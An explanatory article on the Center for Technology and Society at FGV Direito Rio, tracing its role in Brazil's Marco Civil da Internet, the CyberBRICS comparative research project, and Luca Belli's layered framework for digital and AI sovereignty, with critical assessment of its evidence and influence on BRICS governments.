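# The Center for Technology and Society at FGV's Rio de Janeiro Law School and the Work of Luca Belli

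## What is the Center for Technology and Society, and who has led it?

The Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV) is a research center on law and digital technology at FGV Direito Rio, the Rio de Janeiro law school of the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a Brazilian teaching and research institution. Ronaldo Lemos, a lawyer who works on intellectual property and technology, founded the center in 2003, and Luca Belli, a specialist in internet regulation, directs it now. Its staff helped write the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on the rights and duties of internet users. Since 2018, in a project called CyberBRICS, they have also compared the digital policies of the countries in BRICS, an intergovernmental group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa that has since grown.

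### The school and the center

The law school is only slightly older than the center. Joaquim Falcão founded the school and ran it from 2002 to 2017, and Sérgio Guerra succeeded him. Fortes (2019), in *A institucionalização da educação e da pesquisa jurídica*, traces the school's outlook to a course for young lawyers that FGV, a state university and the American aid agency USAID set up between 1967 and 1972. The idea behind the course was that Brazil needed lawyers who could redesign its institutions, and that memorising doctrine would not produce them.

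Lemos described the center's purpose similarly in an interview for *Centre Highlights Brazil’s Leadership In IP, Free/Open Source Issues* (New, 2006). The school wanted research that took a long-term view of Brazilian institutions, and it began with intellectual property because those rules determine who gets access to knowledge. In line with that focus, the center's projects at the time gave legal support to free software developers, prepared amendments to Brazilian copyright law, and, with partners in South Africa and the United Kingdom, studied how businesses could earn money while giving content away.

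The money came from the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Initiative, the International Development Research Centre and the Brazilian government, chiefly its Ministry of Science and Technology. The government had also commissioned a study from the center on regulating free software, so it was already a paying client about three years before its Ministry of Justice and the center worked on a law together.

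In 2010 the school hired Henry Steiner, a Harvard law professor who had taught on the old course, to evaluate the school. According to Fortes, Steiner singled out two of its research centers for their international standing. One was CTS-FGV, which had a regular exchange with Harvard's internet research center.

The agenda has moved a long way since then. In CTS-FGV's *Center for Technology and Society*, its current web page, the center describes its mission as the study of the legal, social and cultural effects of information technology, and the topics are now data protection, cybersecurity, online platforms, digital infrastructure and AI. A research group on data and AI regulation meets every week and wants its results to reach both companies and the national data protection authority. Other groups study:

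- online hate speech and political violence against women and minorities;
- competition rules that bind digital companies in advance, before any abuse;
- content moderation during elections;
- "Open Health", a government plan for data sharing among private health providers.

For one project, researchers read the transparency commitments of the ten most downloaded social media apps in Brazil and checked them against international standards.

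The same page lists 22 researchers. Many are master's or doctoral students, or practising lawyers with posts elsewhere, so the full-time group is probably much smaller. The center also has many visiting professors and fellows, a number of them from Russia, India, China and South Africa and attached to CyberBRICS. Ian Brown, formerly of Oxford and the British government, is one of the visiting professors.

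The center's current funding is less clear than its funding in 2006, because its page gives no budget or general list of funders. Some individual grants are known, however. The European Union supports "Media and Democracy", a project of FGV's communication school. A researcher linked to the center coordinates the project for 2023 to 2025, according to FGV Rio Law's *Yasmin Curzi*.

### Lemos and the Creative Commons licences

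The center's first large project was adapting the Creative Commons licences to Brazilian law. Creative Commons is an international project that offers authors ready-made copyright licences, which give everybody permission in advance to copy and share a work on conditions such as credit or no commercial use. A licence only works if it fits the copyright statute of the country where people rely on it. In 2004 Lemos led the adaptation of version 2.0 of the licences, which made Brazil the third country to adopt them. The same effort produced hybrid licences that combined the Creative Commons format with the Free Software Foundation's terms, for use with the federal government's free software.

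Lemos made an economic case for the licences, telling New that they make permission cheap and that cheap access to information matters most to developing countries. Artists, non-governmental organisations and Trama, then Brazil's biggest recording company, adopted the licences, and the education department built a public-domain portal on the same model. New's article relies heavily on the center's own account and has no figures for how many works carried the licences.

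### The Marco Civil, from consultation to law

*Marco Civil da Internet in Brazil*, a case study in Participedia, a database on public participation, traces the Marco Civil to a dispute over Bill 84/1999 on cybercrime. Politician Eduardo Azeredo's version of the bill would have created new offences and required all users to identify themselves before going online. Opponents called it the "digital AI-5", after the decree that suspended political rights under Brazil's military dictatorship. They argued that a country should define internet users' rights before deciding which of their acts are crimes. Arnaudo (2017), in *Brazil, the Internet and the Digital Bill of Rights*, counts the center among the principal advocates of that idea. President Lula's government accepted it and gave the Ministry of Justice the job of defining those rights. The work was guided by ten principles issued in 2009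 by the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, a body of officials, companies, academics and civil society groups.

The ministry opened an online consultation on 29 October 2009, before there was a bill, on a platform linked to the Ministry of Culture. Until 17 December, people commented paragraph by paragraph on a three-part statement of principles covering users' rights, the responsibilities of intermediary companies, and guidelines for government. The second part included net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all data alike. The government compiled the 686 comments from this phase, along with emails, blog posts, tweets and conference resolutions, into a 581-page document.

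The drafters used the results to write a bill and put it online from 8 April to 30 May 2010, where it received 1,141 contributions. The two figures add up to 1,827, but an infojustice account from when the bill reached Congress gives a total of over 2,000. The difference probably comes from contributions made outside the platform, which the organisers also considered.

Participedia draws on a 2016 thesis by Bragatto, who compared the contributions with the texts that followed. More than half of the first-phase contributions were incorporated into the next document, and almost half of the second-phase proposals that Bragatto assessed had some effect on the bill that went to Congress. Those are high rates for a public consultation, but the participants were a narrow group. They were self-selected, most seem to have been specialists, and a few users wrote a large share of the first-phase comments.

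President Dilma Rousseff sent the bill to Congress in late August 2011, with 25 articles in five chapters. The Chamber of Deputies held two hearings and six regional seminars in 2012, and its rapporteur, Alessandro Molon, presented a report that July. The bill then stalled, mainly because telecommunications companies opposed net neutrality. Edward Snowden's disclosure in 2013 that the United States was spying on Brazilian citizens, companies and officials ended the delay, and Rousseff asked Congress to treat the bill as urgent. The Chamber passed it on 25 March 2014 and the Senate on 22 April. Rousseff signed it as Law 12,965/2014 the next day, at an international meeting on internet governance in São Paulo. Arnaudo considers the final text close to the version sent to Congress.

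*Marco Civil vs. Copyright Reform* (Valente, Kira and Ruiz, 2017) compares the consultation with a similar one on copyright that the Ministry of Culture opened a year later. The copyright bill never reached Congress, which suggests how much the politics mattered. An open consultation could give a bill a good text and some legitimacy, but it could not get the bill passed.

### Who gets the credit

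The accounts agree on the ministry's role. Its Secretariat for Legislative Affairs, under Pedro Abramovay, coordinated the process, and the government decided whether to send a bill to Congress. The accounts differ more on the center's role. Participedia describes it as a partner that took part in the development and acted as a consultant to the process. Valente and colleagues write that it helped the ministry build the consultation platform. Arnaudo gives it a larger role, writing that ministry officials and center staff wrote the draft together. These roles are compatible, and the two staffs were not fully separate, since the ministry's project manager for the drafting was also a project leader at the center.

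Biographies of Lemos credit him with the idea for the bill and its first version. He ran the center throughout the consultation, so much of the work credited to him was also the center's. But many people shaped the bill as it went through two rounds of public comment and a ministry's legal department, and the demand for a civil law before a criminal one came from a whole movement.

Lemos also co-founded the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a separate organisation. ITS Rio's *Marco Civil da Internet (Brazilian Civil Rights Framework for the Internet)* credits the institute's directors with leading the team that gave the ministry legal and strategic support, and doesn't mention the center. The directors deserve that credit, but leaving out the center is confusing because they still worked at FGV when the consultation closed in May 2010. As an organisation, ITS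 Rio could at most have helped with the last stretch in Congress.

### A dissent about what the law achieved

Hoskins (2021) doubts that the Marco Civil is worth taking credit for. In *Negating Neutrality*, a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, he calls the law "neither substantively civic, nor universal". He was in Congress on the night of the Chamber's vote and shared the general delight, but changed his mind while working through every version of the bill, the consultation records and his interviews with officials, companies and activists. He objects that the law protects individuals through privacy, free expression and net neutrality, but leaves alone the source of internet companies' power, their control of a concentrated market in information. Web platforms, telecommunications companies and Brazil's media groups all helped to shape the text. He argues that a law challenging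 them would have needed collective and structural rules.

Most scholars of the Marco Civil see it as an unlikely victory for a free and open internet, as Hoskins acknowledges. They compare it with what could have happened without it, since Brazil might have had Azeredo's criminal bill and no net neutrality rule. Participedia adds that social movements won both in the content of the law and in how it came about.

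Hoskins's own interviews partly support the defenders. Early versions of the bill would have stopped telecommunications companies from inspecting the data they carried and from selling different kinds of access, except by speed. An executive of their trade association told him, "What we wanted effectively was paid prioritization." A senior researcher at the center said the companies spread confusion in Brasília instead of arguing the merits. Their resistance suggests that the law threatened their interests. The criticism is much stronger for the web platforms. The telecommunications lobby saw them as the winners, and one of its allies in the Chamber, Eduardo Cunha, called the bill "the law of Facebook". The Marco Civil did restrain the telecommunications companies, but Hoskins seems to be right about the platforms' market power.

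### After Lemos

A BBC Brasil interview of 24 June 2013, republished by IHU (2013), describes Lemos as the center's coordinator and the MIT Media Lab's representative in Brazil. He left the center soon afterwards, as did Sérgio Branco. Branco taught at the law school from 2006 to 2013 and became a director of ITS Rio, according to the University of Geneva's *Sérgio Branco*.

The record for the next several years is incomplete. WordDisk's *Ronaldo Lemos*, a copy of an older encyclopedia article, lists Lemos as director until 2013 and Nelson Jobim, a former Supreme Court justice, as his successor. This is weak evidence for Jobim's appointment, and no dated FGV document has been found that confirms the appointment, its length or its end.

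There is better evidence that Marília Maciel led the center, though not that she held the title of director. CircleID's *Marília Maciel*, a profile on an internet policy site that she joined in July 2013, lists her as "Executive Manager and researcher" of the center. Digital Watch's *Direitos Humanos no Ambiente Digital* reproduces the programme of a conference the center held on platforms' terms of use, which she opened as the center's *gestora*, or manager. Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Marília Maciel*, a later biography, lists her as a former coordinator. Jobim may have held the title of director while Maciel ran the center from day to day, which would reconcile the sources, but this is a guess.

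The usual accounts leave out a third name, Ivar Hartmann. He was a professor at the law school until 2020 and coordinated the center along with two other research projects, according to Insper's *Ivar Alberto Glasherster Martins Lange Hartmann*, his page at the São Paulo university where he now teaches. IPIE's *Ivar Hartmann*, a second biography, also says he led the center. Neither gives the years, but he must have served between Lemos's departure and 2020, probably after Maciel.

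The school's governance may explain some of this vagueness. Fortes reports that Steiner's evaluation found it centralised, with no tenure for professors and no formal vote on the school's direction. Under such an arrangement, a research center can change leaders without an election or a public notice.

### Luca Belli

Belli has a master's degree in law from Turin and a doctorate in public law from Panthéon-Assas in Paris, and before joining FGV he worked on net neutrality for the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, according to FGV Rio Law's *Luca Belli*. He had also consulted for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet.

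Belli had joined the center as a researcher by 2016 at the latest, judging from his publications. Centre de droit public comparé's *Luca Belli*, a page at his old university, describes him as a senior researcher at the center and lists his work from 2015 to 2017. Much of it is about net neutrality. One article discusses zero rating, in which a mobile operator doesn't count the data customers use on chosen apps, and compares the result with Minitel, the closed French network that preceded the web. Other work is about the contracts that users accept when they join a platform. Belli and Jamila Venturini treated these terms of service as a private form of regulation. They and Maciel were also part of a team that analysed such contracts from a human rights standpoint in a 2016 book sponsored by the Council of Europe. With this work the center turned its attention to the companies that, according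 to Hoskins, the Marco Civil had treated leniently.

The date Belli became head is also uncertain. His law school page lists him as director without a starting year. Internet Policy Review's *Luca Belli*, an earlier biography, describes him as head of CyberBRICS and only as a professor at the center. CyberBRICS began in 2018, so he most likely took over after that, probably when Hartmann left FGV in 2020. According to Tech Policy Press' *Luca Belli*, he was still director in 2026, and he also edited an Oxford journal on data privacy law, directed a Latin American conference on the same subject and sat on Brazilian government advisory bodies.

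## What has the CyberBRICS project found, and have the BRICS governments used it?

In 2017 Belli and Cristiana Gonzalez, a colleague at the center, used the name CyberBRICS for a workshop they proposed to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy (Belli and Gonzalez, 2017, *IGF 2017 WS #261 CyberBRICS*). Belli started a research project under that name the next year. FGV says it chose these countries because it expected most internet growth over the next decade to happen in Asia, Latin America and Africa, mainly in the BRICS countries, and expected much of the new data, innovation and policy to come from there too. *CyberBRICS* (Belli, 2021) adds that the five countries' digital policies affect about 3.2 billion residents, plus any foreigner who uses their technology or trades digital goods with them.

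Belli recruits fellows who follow particular countries, and works with universities and institutes in Moscow, New Delhi, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Cape Town. The fellows describe each country's laws, institutions and policies under shared headings, so a reader of the 2021 book can compare the Chinese section on cybercrime with the Russian or Indian one. This method is good for comparing written law but less useful for finding out how police and regulators behave. The team also wants to identify good practices and propose policies, so the project is partly advocacy.

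BRICS has since added Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, and Saudi Arabia's membership was still pending when Belli wrote about the enlargement in 2025. The project's events have at least partly reflected this change. ISOC Live's *Digital Transformation and Meaningful Connectivity in the BRICS* (2025) lists speakers from Egypt and Ethiopia at a project webinar that April. But the main books still compare only the original five members.

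### Three books

The 2021 cybersecurity book covers data protection, consumer protection, cybercrime, public order and cyberdefence. Belli finds the most change in data protection, where all five governments had recently passed or revised rules. They differ more on cybercrime. The main treaty on cybercrime is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, which helps police in different countries work together. When the book appeared, South Africa was the only one of the five to have signed it. Russia had not joined, although it was then a member of the Council of Europe.

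The countries also disagree about how far a state should reshape the internet to fit its national borders. Russia went furthest, with its 2019 law on "internet sovereignty". Belli links that law to the difficulty of policing a cross-border network without shared arrangements between states.

Belli edited the second book, on digital sovereignty, with Min Jiang, a communication scholar who had joined the project in 2019 as its China fellow. The book took almost three years, according to Jiang and Belli's *Acknowledgments*, and Cambridge University Press published it in 2024. Its contributors write about subjects including electronic payments, smart cities and the history of digital sovereignty, according to FGV's *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries*. Belli uses the term to mean a country's ability to understand, develop and regulate digital technology. A government that can ban a foreign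 service but cannot understand it or build an alternative would have only part of that ability.

Belli later drew on this work for an article on AI, the newest field to which he applies the idea. Belli (2025), in *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries*, argues that the five share several motives. They want to depend less on foreign technology, keep room to write their own rules, develop their industries and have more say in global governance. Their approaches differ much more:

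| Country | Main features of the approach | Weaknesses Belli names |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Public investment in research, computing and skills | Financing and coordination |
| Russia | National security, control of information and data flows | Less civilian innovation and foreign collaboration; possibly weak liability and consumer rules |
| India | Public digital systems for identity and payments, large start-up sector | Overlapping ministries and rules, immature protection of rights, foreign computing |
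| China | Strong regulation together with state support for industry | None |
| South Africa | Constitutional rights together with innovation policy | None |

CyberBRICS produced its third book, *SmartBRICS*, with the United Nations University's unit on electronic governance. Its editors, Belli and Magalhães (2026), who also wrote the chapter *Brazil*, chose to cover the expansion of internet connections and the move of public services online, two subjects they consider neglected. All five governments want both, but their starting points were unequal, according to the project's earlier work. In China, heavy state investment in infrastructure was among the main causes of the internet's growth. In South Africa, the government failed for over a decade to release radio spectrum that mobile operators wanted. Hadzic, Aguera and Gillwald, writing for CyberBRICS, report that operators and analysts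 partly blame this for the high price of mobile data. It makes sense to study the two subjects together because an online public service is of little use to somebody who can't afford the connection.

### Five data protection regimes compared

The project has taken its comparison furthest on data protection, where it has gone from describing laws to making a proposal to governments. Digital Watch's *Value and regulation of personal data in the BRICS* summarises a talk in which Belli listed what had changed in each country. Brazil passed its General Data Protection Law (LGPD) in 2018. Russia updated its rules, and India recognised privacy as a fundamental right. China put data protection and data security into a cybersecurity law, and South Africa set up a regulator to apply an act it had passed in 2013. Since the talk, China has added a general law on personal information (2021) and India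 a data protection act (2023).

The five countries' data protection laws have much in common. All now limit the purposes for which an organisation may use personal data, and let people see and correct what it holds about them. *Data protection frameworks emerging in the BRICS countries*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds several elements "extraordinarily similar" even though the countries never agreed on the content of their laws. The most likely reason is that the drafters used the same models, above all the European Union's data protection regulation and the guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

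Belli also connects the reforms with the 2017 BRICS summit in Xiamen, where the leaders agreed to advocate data protection together. The dates don't fit that explanation very well, because the summit took place in September, after India's Supreme Court had ruled on privacy in August and China's cybersecurity law had taken effect in June. The shared models explain the reforms' similarity better.

The differences are largest in rules that involve state power over data. Chinese law requires some data to stay in the country, and Russia also has strict controls on data flows. In both countries the body that enforces data protection also orders the blocking of websites, whereas South Africa's regulator deals with privacy and access to information. Rules can differ in force even when one inspired the other. European companies must report a data breach to the authority within 72 hours where feasible,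 while the Brazilian article inspired by this rule requires notice within a "reasonable time", which the national authority defines.

Belli proposes legal interoperability, meaning national rules compatible enough for data and services to cross borders lawfully. In *Data Protection in the BRICS Countries*, Belli (2020) argues that the countries could build on their existing similarities. The BRICS plan for practical cooperation on digital security and the group's joint structure for science and technology give them channels for doing so. Belli and Doneda (2022), in an article with the same title, add that compatible rules would benefit individuals as well as trade.

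According to the description on The Living Library, the project's later book on personal data proposes model contractual clauses. If a Brazilian hospital wanted an Indian laboratory to analyse patient records, for example, the two would sign a standard contract in which the laboratory promises to protect the records to an agreed level. Both countries' authorities would accept that contract as sufficient, so neither country would need to rewrite its law.

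This would probably work for many commercial transfers, but a contract between two companies doesn't bind a government. The European Union's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States because American law gave too little protection against government surveillance. Belli cites that judgment in the 2021 book. The same objection would apply to data sent to Russia or China, and similar wording in the privacy laws doesn't resolve it. China and India are also big enough to regulate at their own pace, so they have less reason than smaller economies to adjust to others' rules.

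### Contacts with governments

The project had early contact with Chinese officials. On 10 December 2019 it held a seminar in Rio with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the Chinese internet, and with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies. CyberBRICS's *China-Brazil Internet Governance Seminar* records that a vice minister, Sheng Ronghua, attended and called for cooperation on technologies such as 5G. Belli presented an advance edition of the cybersecurity book and gave the delegation a copy. He described the book as a step towards making the countries' digital policies compatible.

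Belli submitted the 2020 paper on legal interoperability to the same academy, for publications of the World Internet Conference, China's official internet policy meeting. He spoke at the conference in 2021. According to CyberBRICS, the team attended the next year and announced two papers for the conference's report. Belli's 2025 article on AI appeared in the official *Chinese Journal of Cyberspace*, and he presented it at the conference that November.

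In Brazil, cooperation was closest in 2025, when the country held the BRICS presidency. The center and the foreign ministry organised a webinar in February and another on data governance. CyberBRICS's *AI Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries* (2025) describes the February webinar. The April webinar on connectivity was part of a series meant to prepare for the leaders' summit in July.

The event closest to a negotiation was a webinar on the data economy, which the industry and foreign ministries held on 18 March as part of the work of the BRICS contact group on trade. Belli gave the introductory lecture, on data and digital sovereignty, according to the programme in BRICS Brasil's *BRICS promotes webinar on data economy in the digital economy community* (2025).

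### Did the governments use the research?

About nine weeks later, on 21 May, trade ministers approved the BRICS Data Economy Governance Understanding, which came out of the same contact group. Much of it resembles what Belli had proposed. The ministers want to secure "data sovereignty" while letting data cross borders, to make national rules interoperable, and to work towards a framework for transfers that all members recognise.

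The Understanding is also weaker than the project's proposal. It contains no model clauses, and the ministers made the transfer framework subject to national law. They accepted requirements to keep data inside a country when these serve "legitimate public policy objectives", but didn't say which objectives count. They also claimed that each state has a sovereign right to "own and regulate" data. Belli defines sovereignty mostly in terms of ability, and owning data doesn't make a state able to use it.

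The ministers cite neither the project nor Belli, and some evidence suggests that the idea had other origins. At the March webinar, Ambassador Philip Fox-Drummond Gough of the foreign ministry said that Brazil had made the data gap a priority because recognition of the issue had grown during 2024, according to BRICS Brasil's *Brasil holds webinar on the importance of the data economy*. Officials had therefore picked the subject before Belli's lecture. BRICS Brasil's *BRICS approves joint declaration for fairer more inclusive global trade* reports that Vice-President Geraldo Alckmin said the Brazilian presidency had proposed the Understanding. If the project did influence the text, it most likely did so through Brazilian officials, but no known draft or official's account shows such influence.

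The BRICS leaders' statement on AI in July 2025 is a similar case. The leaders call digital sovereignty central to global AI governance and defend each country's right to regulate AI, do its own research and train its own people. They also mention meaningful connectivity, digital literacy and data protection, all of which are on Belli's list of what a country needs for AI sovereignty, but these terms are common in United Nations bodies and development policy. The leaders never use the phrase "AI sovereignty" or name CyberBRICS, FGV or Belli. They do name UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so they were willing to credit a source. Belli interprets the statement as a landmark for AI sovereignty.

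A closer phrase appears in BRICS Brasil's *BRICS approves declaration and advances sustainable industrial agenda*, which reports that BRICS industry ministers created a "Sovereign AI" initiative in 2025. By then Nvidia, the American chip company, had been promoting "sovereign AI" for more than a year, so the ministers could have taken the words from the technology industry.

BRICS ministers recommitted themselves to the AI statement in September 2025 and again in 2026, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. At the New Delhi summit in September 2026, the leaders backed sovereign digital ecosystems and public digital systems that work across borders, according to IANS's *India shows way forward on multipolar digital economy at BRICS Summit* (2026). Belli would agree with that combination, but India had its own reasons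 to propose it, since it already runs such systems and has signed cooperation agreements on them with 24 countries.

One more direct sign of official use comes from Brazil. According to a headline on FGV's project page, Anatel, the country's telecommunications regulator, cited a study by a professor at the law school while promoting a new model of internet access. The study may not have come from CyberBRICS, however.

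### Sovereignty as a cover for control

A government can use digital sovereignty, the authority to regulate every digital system on its territory, to protect citizens from foreign companies, but also to block news sites or keep data where its police can easily get it. Russia's sovereignty law is the standard example of this danger, and the project covered it critically. Andrey Shcherbovich, a Russian legal scholar, reported for CyberBRICS in 2019 that the lower house had backed the bill by 334 votes to 47 on first reading, and noted objections from companies, civil society and even the state audit office.

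Belli replies that sovereignty doesn't mean isolation. In the 2025 article he presents it as a claim to help decide the rules of a shared digital order, and he includes the state's duty to respect fundamental rights and provide remedies when it violates them. This definition excludes the worst uses of sovereignty, but a government can accept it and still censor. The 2021 book uses a stricter standard from United Nations human rights bodies, under which a restriction must serve a legitimate aim, be proportionate to it, and be the least intrusive measure that would work. Blocking a whole messaging service to remove a few posts would normally fail that test.

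CyberBRICS has published plenty of criticism of governments, despite the worry that researchers who depend on them for access will criticise them less. Its work has covered Russian state propaganda during the pandemic and Indian users who found Reddit and Telegram blocked on government orders. Its funding doesn't seem to discourage criticism either. The law school sponsors the project, and grants from the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation, both American, covered most of the cost of making the sovereignty book free to read.

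In the 2025 article, Belli mentions the spread of surveillance technology in India and the dominance of security law in Russia, but he doesn't criticize China. He lists "content moderation" among China's strong regulatory frameworks and doesn't mention censorship. He doesn't criticize South Africa either, and the profiles are short, so the omission alone proves little. But his source for the Chinese profile is a 2024 study by A. Ma, whose title describes China's policy as a mix of "restrictive and facilitative" measures. Belli, writing for a Chinese official journal, replaced "restrictive" with "strong".

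## What does Belli mean by AI sovereignty, and does his framework hold up?

Belli's idea of AI sovereignty is his idea of digital sovereignty applied to AI. He defines it as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, so that it keeps control, agency and self-determination over them. In *Exploring the Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE) of Brazil*, Belli (2023) began by criticizing the policy debate because governments were busy drafting AI laws, but a law is only one of the things a country needs. He argued that a state that uses only foreign AI would probably become a "digital colony", however good its rules.

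The European Union is good evidence for this claim. It has a general AI law, but its companies do only about 7% of the world's corporate research in software and internet technology, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026), a study from the Brookings Institution in Washington and a Brussels institute. American and Chinese companies together do over 85%. The EU has since begun to shift effort from new rules to computing capacity.

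Even in 2023, Belli wanted countries to have several suppliers, people who understand the systems, some development of their own and rules they can enforce, rather than self-sufficiency. This would protect them from foreign sanctions, extraterritorial laws and supply chain disruptions. He also argues that the right to self-determination, recognised in the United Nations Charter and human rights covenants, includes choosing one's own technology. That is his own extension of the law, since no treaty recognises a right to AI sovereignty.

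### The eight layers

Belli calls the things a country needs for AI sovereignty Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE) and arranges them in eight layers. He renamed most of them in his September essay, *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026).

| Layer in 2023 | How dependence limits a country | Layer in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Foreign companies hold the data that local developers need | Data |
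| Algorithmic governance | The owner of a closed model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it | Software and models |
| Computational capacity | Without secure access to chips and data centres, nobody can train or run large models | Hardware and infrastructure |
| Meaningful connectivity | People with poor or partial internet access can't freely use or build AI services | Meaningful connectivity |
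| Reliable electrical power | Shortages and high prices hold back data centres | Energy and mineral resources |
| Digitally literate population | The country can buy systems but not inspect, adapt or replace them | Capable and resilient "humanware" |
| Strong cybersecurity | Attackers or a foreign security supplier can interrupt vital systems | Cybersecurity |
| Appropriate regulatory framework | Developers abroad decide what counts as acceptable AI | AI safety frameworks |

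Some of the changes only widen a layer. Energy now includes the minerals used in hardware, and "humanware" includes a society's ability to resist manipulation. The last layer changed more, from data protection law, AI law and ethics in 2023 to making sure that models are robust, predictable and in line with national standards in 2026. Belli doesn't explain why, but he probably dropped regulation as a separate layer because he now treats it as a tool for every layer.

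His lists still don't agree with each other. In August 2026, a month before the essay, Belli and Ahmad Bhinder used twelve layers in *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote it for the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), a Riyadh-based intergovernmental body where Bhinder is a policy director. The four additions are finance, supply chains, technical standards, and resistance to disinformation and foreign influence. The last came from an earlier expansion of the framework. They also counted regulation twice, keeping it as a layer and listing it among five kinds of action that governments should take in every layer.

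### Brazil, layer by layer

Brazil did best on electricity when Belli assessed it in 2023. It was energy independent and met 70% to 80% of its needs from renewable sources, mainly hydropower, so few countries were better placed to host data centres. But planning was poor, so a dry year could raise prices considerably.

His most original argument connects internet access with the data available for training AI models. The number of Brazilians online had doubled in ten years, but he wrote that over 70% of them, and about 85% of those on lower incomes, mainly used the few apps covered by zero-rating plans. These are usually the dominant social media platforms, so their owners collect most of the data about Brazilian users, and local companies have little data to train models on.

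The 70% figure may not describe everybody online, because Belli takes it from a 2021 survey by Idec, a consumer group, whose title restricts it to Brazil's middle and lower income classes. The argument also fits recommendation and advertising systems better than large language models. Records of what people click on matter a lot for the first group, but companies train large language models mostly on text, much of it from the public web.

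On data law, Brazil had the LGPD and a good open data policy, but enforcement was only beginning, especially for generative AI.

Belli thinks Brazil went backwards on software. From 2003, President Lula's first government promoted free and open software, and the center was doing legal work in this area at the time. Michel Temer's government reversed the policy in 2016, and public bodies turned to foreign suppliers. Brazil's other software programmes did too little to create demand. Belli contrasts Brazil with China, where the state buys domestic software, and with South Korea, which trained its population in the late 1990s.

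On computing, Lula's third government revived a semiconductor support programme and suspended the sale of Ceitec, which Belli calls Latin America's only chip producer. But owning a chip company doesn't give a country the advanced processors that large models need. Belli also objected that rented cloud services don't help much if the supplier ignores national law. Two large American companies offered online education platforms in Brazil without mentioning how they complied with the LGPD.

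The other three layers had a similar gap between rules and capacity:

- A digital education law of January 2023 was promising, but policy still concentrated on students and neglected adults, whose jobs AI may change.
- Telecoms, banking and electricity each had cybersecurity rules, but Brazil had no general law or national agency. The center had proposed both.
- The AI bill left important terms for a regulator to specify later.

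Belli was harshest about the 2021 national AI strategy, which put nobody in charge of carrying it out and gave no way to assess progress.

Brazil now has a more concrete plan. The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan runs through 2028 with a stated investment of about 23 billion reais, according to Tanner and colleagues, and includes major upgrades to the national supercomputers. This answers part of Belli's criticism and addresses the weak financing he still saw in 2025. But the sum is a planned investment and doesn't show how much computing capacity Brazil has added.

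Brazil's record on software also looks better than it did in the 2023 paper. Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, has about 172 million users. Belli and Bhinder cite it as an example of public digital infrastructure, which can reduce dependence on private platforms. They still name Brazil as a country where zero rating causes concern, and contrast it with India, which banned the practice. The rest of the 2023 assessment may be out of date, including its finding that Brazil had no cybersecurity law.

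### Agency, interoperability and openness

In the September 2026 essay, Belli adds three pillars, which describe what a country should be able to do in each layer. The first is agency, the ability to make real choices while depending on others. A government that doesn't own every layer still has agency if it can change suppliers, set conditions, adapt systems to local languages and help write international rules.

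Interoperability makes those choices affordable. If a health ministry keeps its records in a format that only one cloud company supports, moving the records may cost too much even when the contract allows it. Common formats and a right to move data lower that cost. Belli adds that standards are of little use without a second supplier, so governments also need an industrial policy that creates alternatives.

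Openness lets newcomers build on code and models that others have published. Belli is more cautious about it than he was in 2023, when he recommended open software as a way for poorer countries to avoid the cost of foreign products. Big companies often put open components into closed products and keep most of the profit. A state also remains dependent on others if it lacks people who can modify or audit open technology.

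Belli and Bhinder make the best practical case for openness. A government that runs public services on a closed foreign model has to accept the owner's decisions about updates, safety filters, prices and access. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the government can run and adapt the model on its own machines.

A country that downloaded a model could keep it, but would still need chips and, sooner or later, a newer model. Tanner and colleagues report 818 million downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, compared with 601 million for American models and 141 million for EU models. The country would probably rely on China or the United States for its next model.

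### Testing a "sovereign" cloud

"Sovereignty-washing" means calling a product or policy sovereign when it leaves the country about as dependent as before. To recognise it, Belli proposes asking whether a project increases the country's ability to make independent choices, whether it reduces lock-in to a supplier, and whether it preserves openness without creating new vulnerabilities. The DCO report has four similar tests, which also cover fundamental rights, competition and data protection.

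The United Arab Emirates is a good test case for them. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, write that its plan for an "AI-native government", with Microsoft and the G42 company Core42 as partners, rests on a "sovereign cloud". G42 is the country's main state-aligned AI group. According to Tanner and colleagues, under G42's 2024 partnership with Microsoft, the UAE owns the physical infrastructure through G42, while Microsoft controls operations and provides the cloud services.

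The arrangement has mixed results on independent choice. The UAE gains advanced computing on its own territory, but gives an American company control over many decisions about governance, compliance and security. The arrangement probably fails on lock-in. Owning the buildings would help G42 bring in another operator, but customers would first have to move their software and data off Microsoft's services. Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus, also relies on American firms for chips, models and operations, so it adds suppliers only from the same country.

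The answer to the third question is also poor, since a change in American policy could now disrupt services inside the UAE. By Belli's standards, this is mostly a foreign-run cloud on national soil. The country's Falcon models do better because a UAE institute developed them and their weights are open, so the government can run and change them without a foreign owner's permission.

Belli doesn't always apply his own tests. The DCO report cites "sovereign" AI infrastructure in the Gulf as an attempt to diversify dependencies, without examining who operates it. Several Gulf states belong to the DCO, which may explain the lack of scrutiny.

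### Cooperative digital sovereignty

Most countries can't afford to build alternatives at every layer. Belli proposes cooperative digital sovereignty, in which states pool infrastructure, rules and investment to gain choices none could afford alone. His model is the internet, where independently run networks exchange traffic through common standards.

The DCO report turns this into a procedure. For each of the twelve layers, a government assesses its strengths and dependencies, then asks whether building at home is realistic and strategically useful. If it is, the government invests; otherwise, it shares facilities with other countries or spreads its purchases among several suppliers. For example, a medium-sized state might pay for its own researchers and specialised applications while using a regional supercomputer and more than one cloud company.

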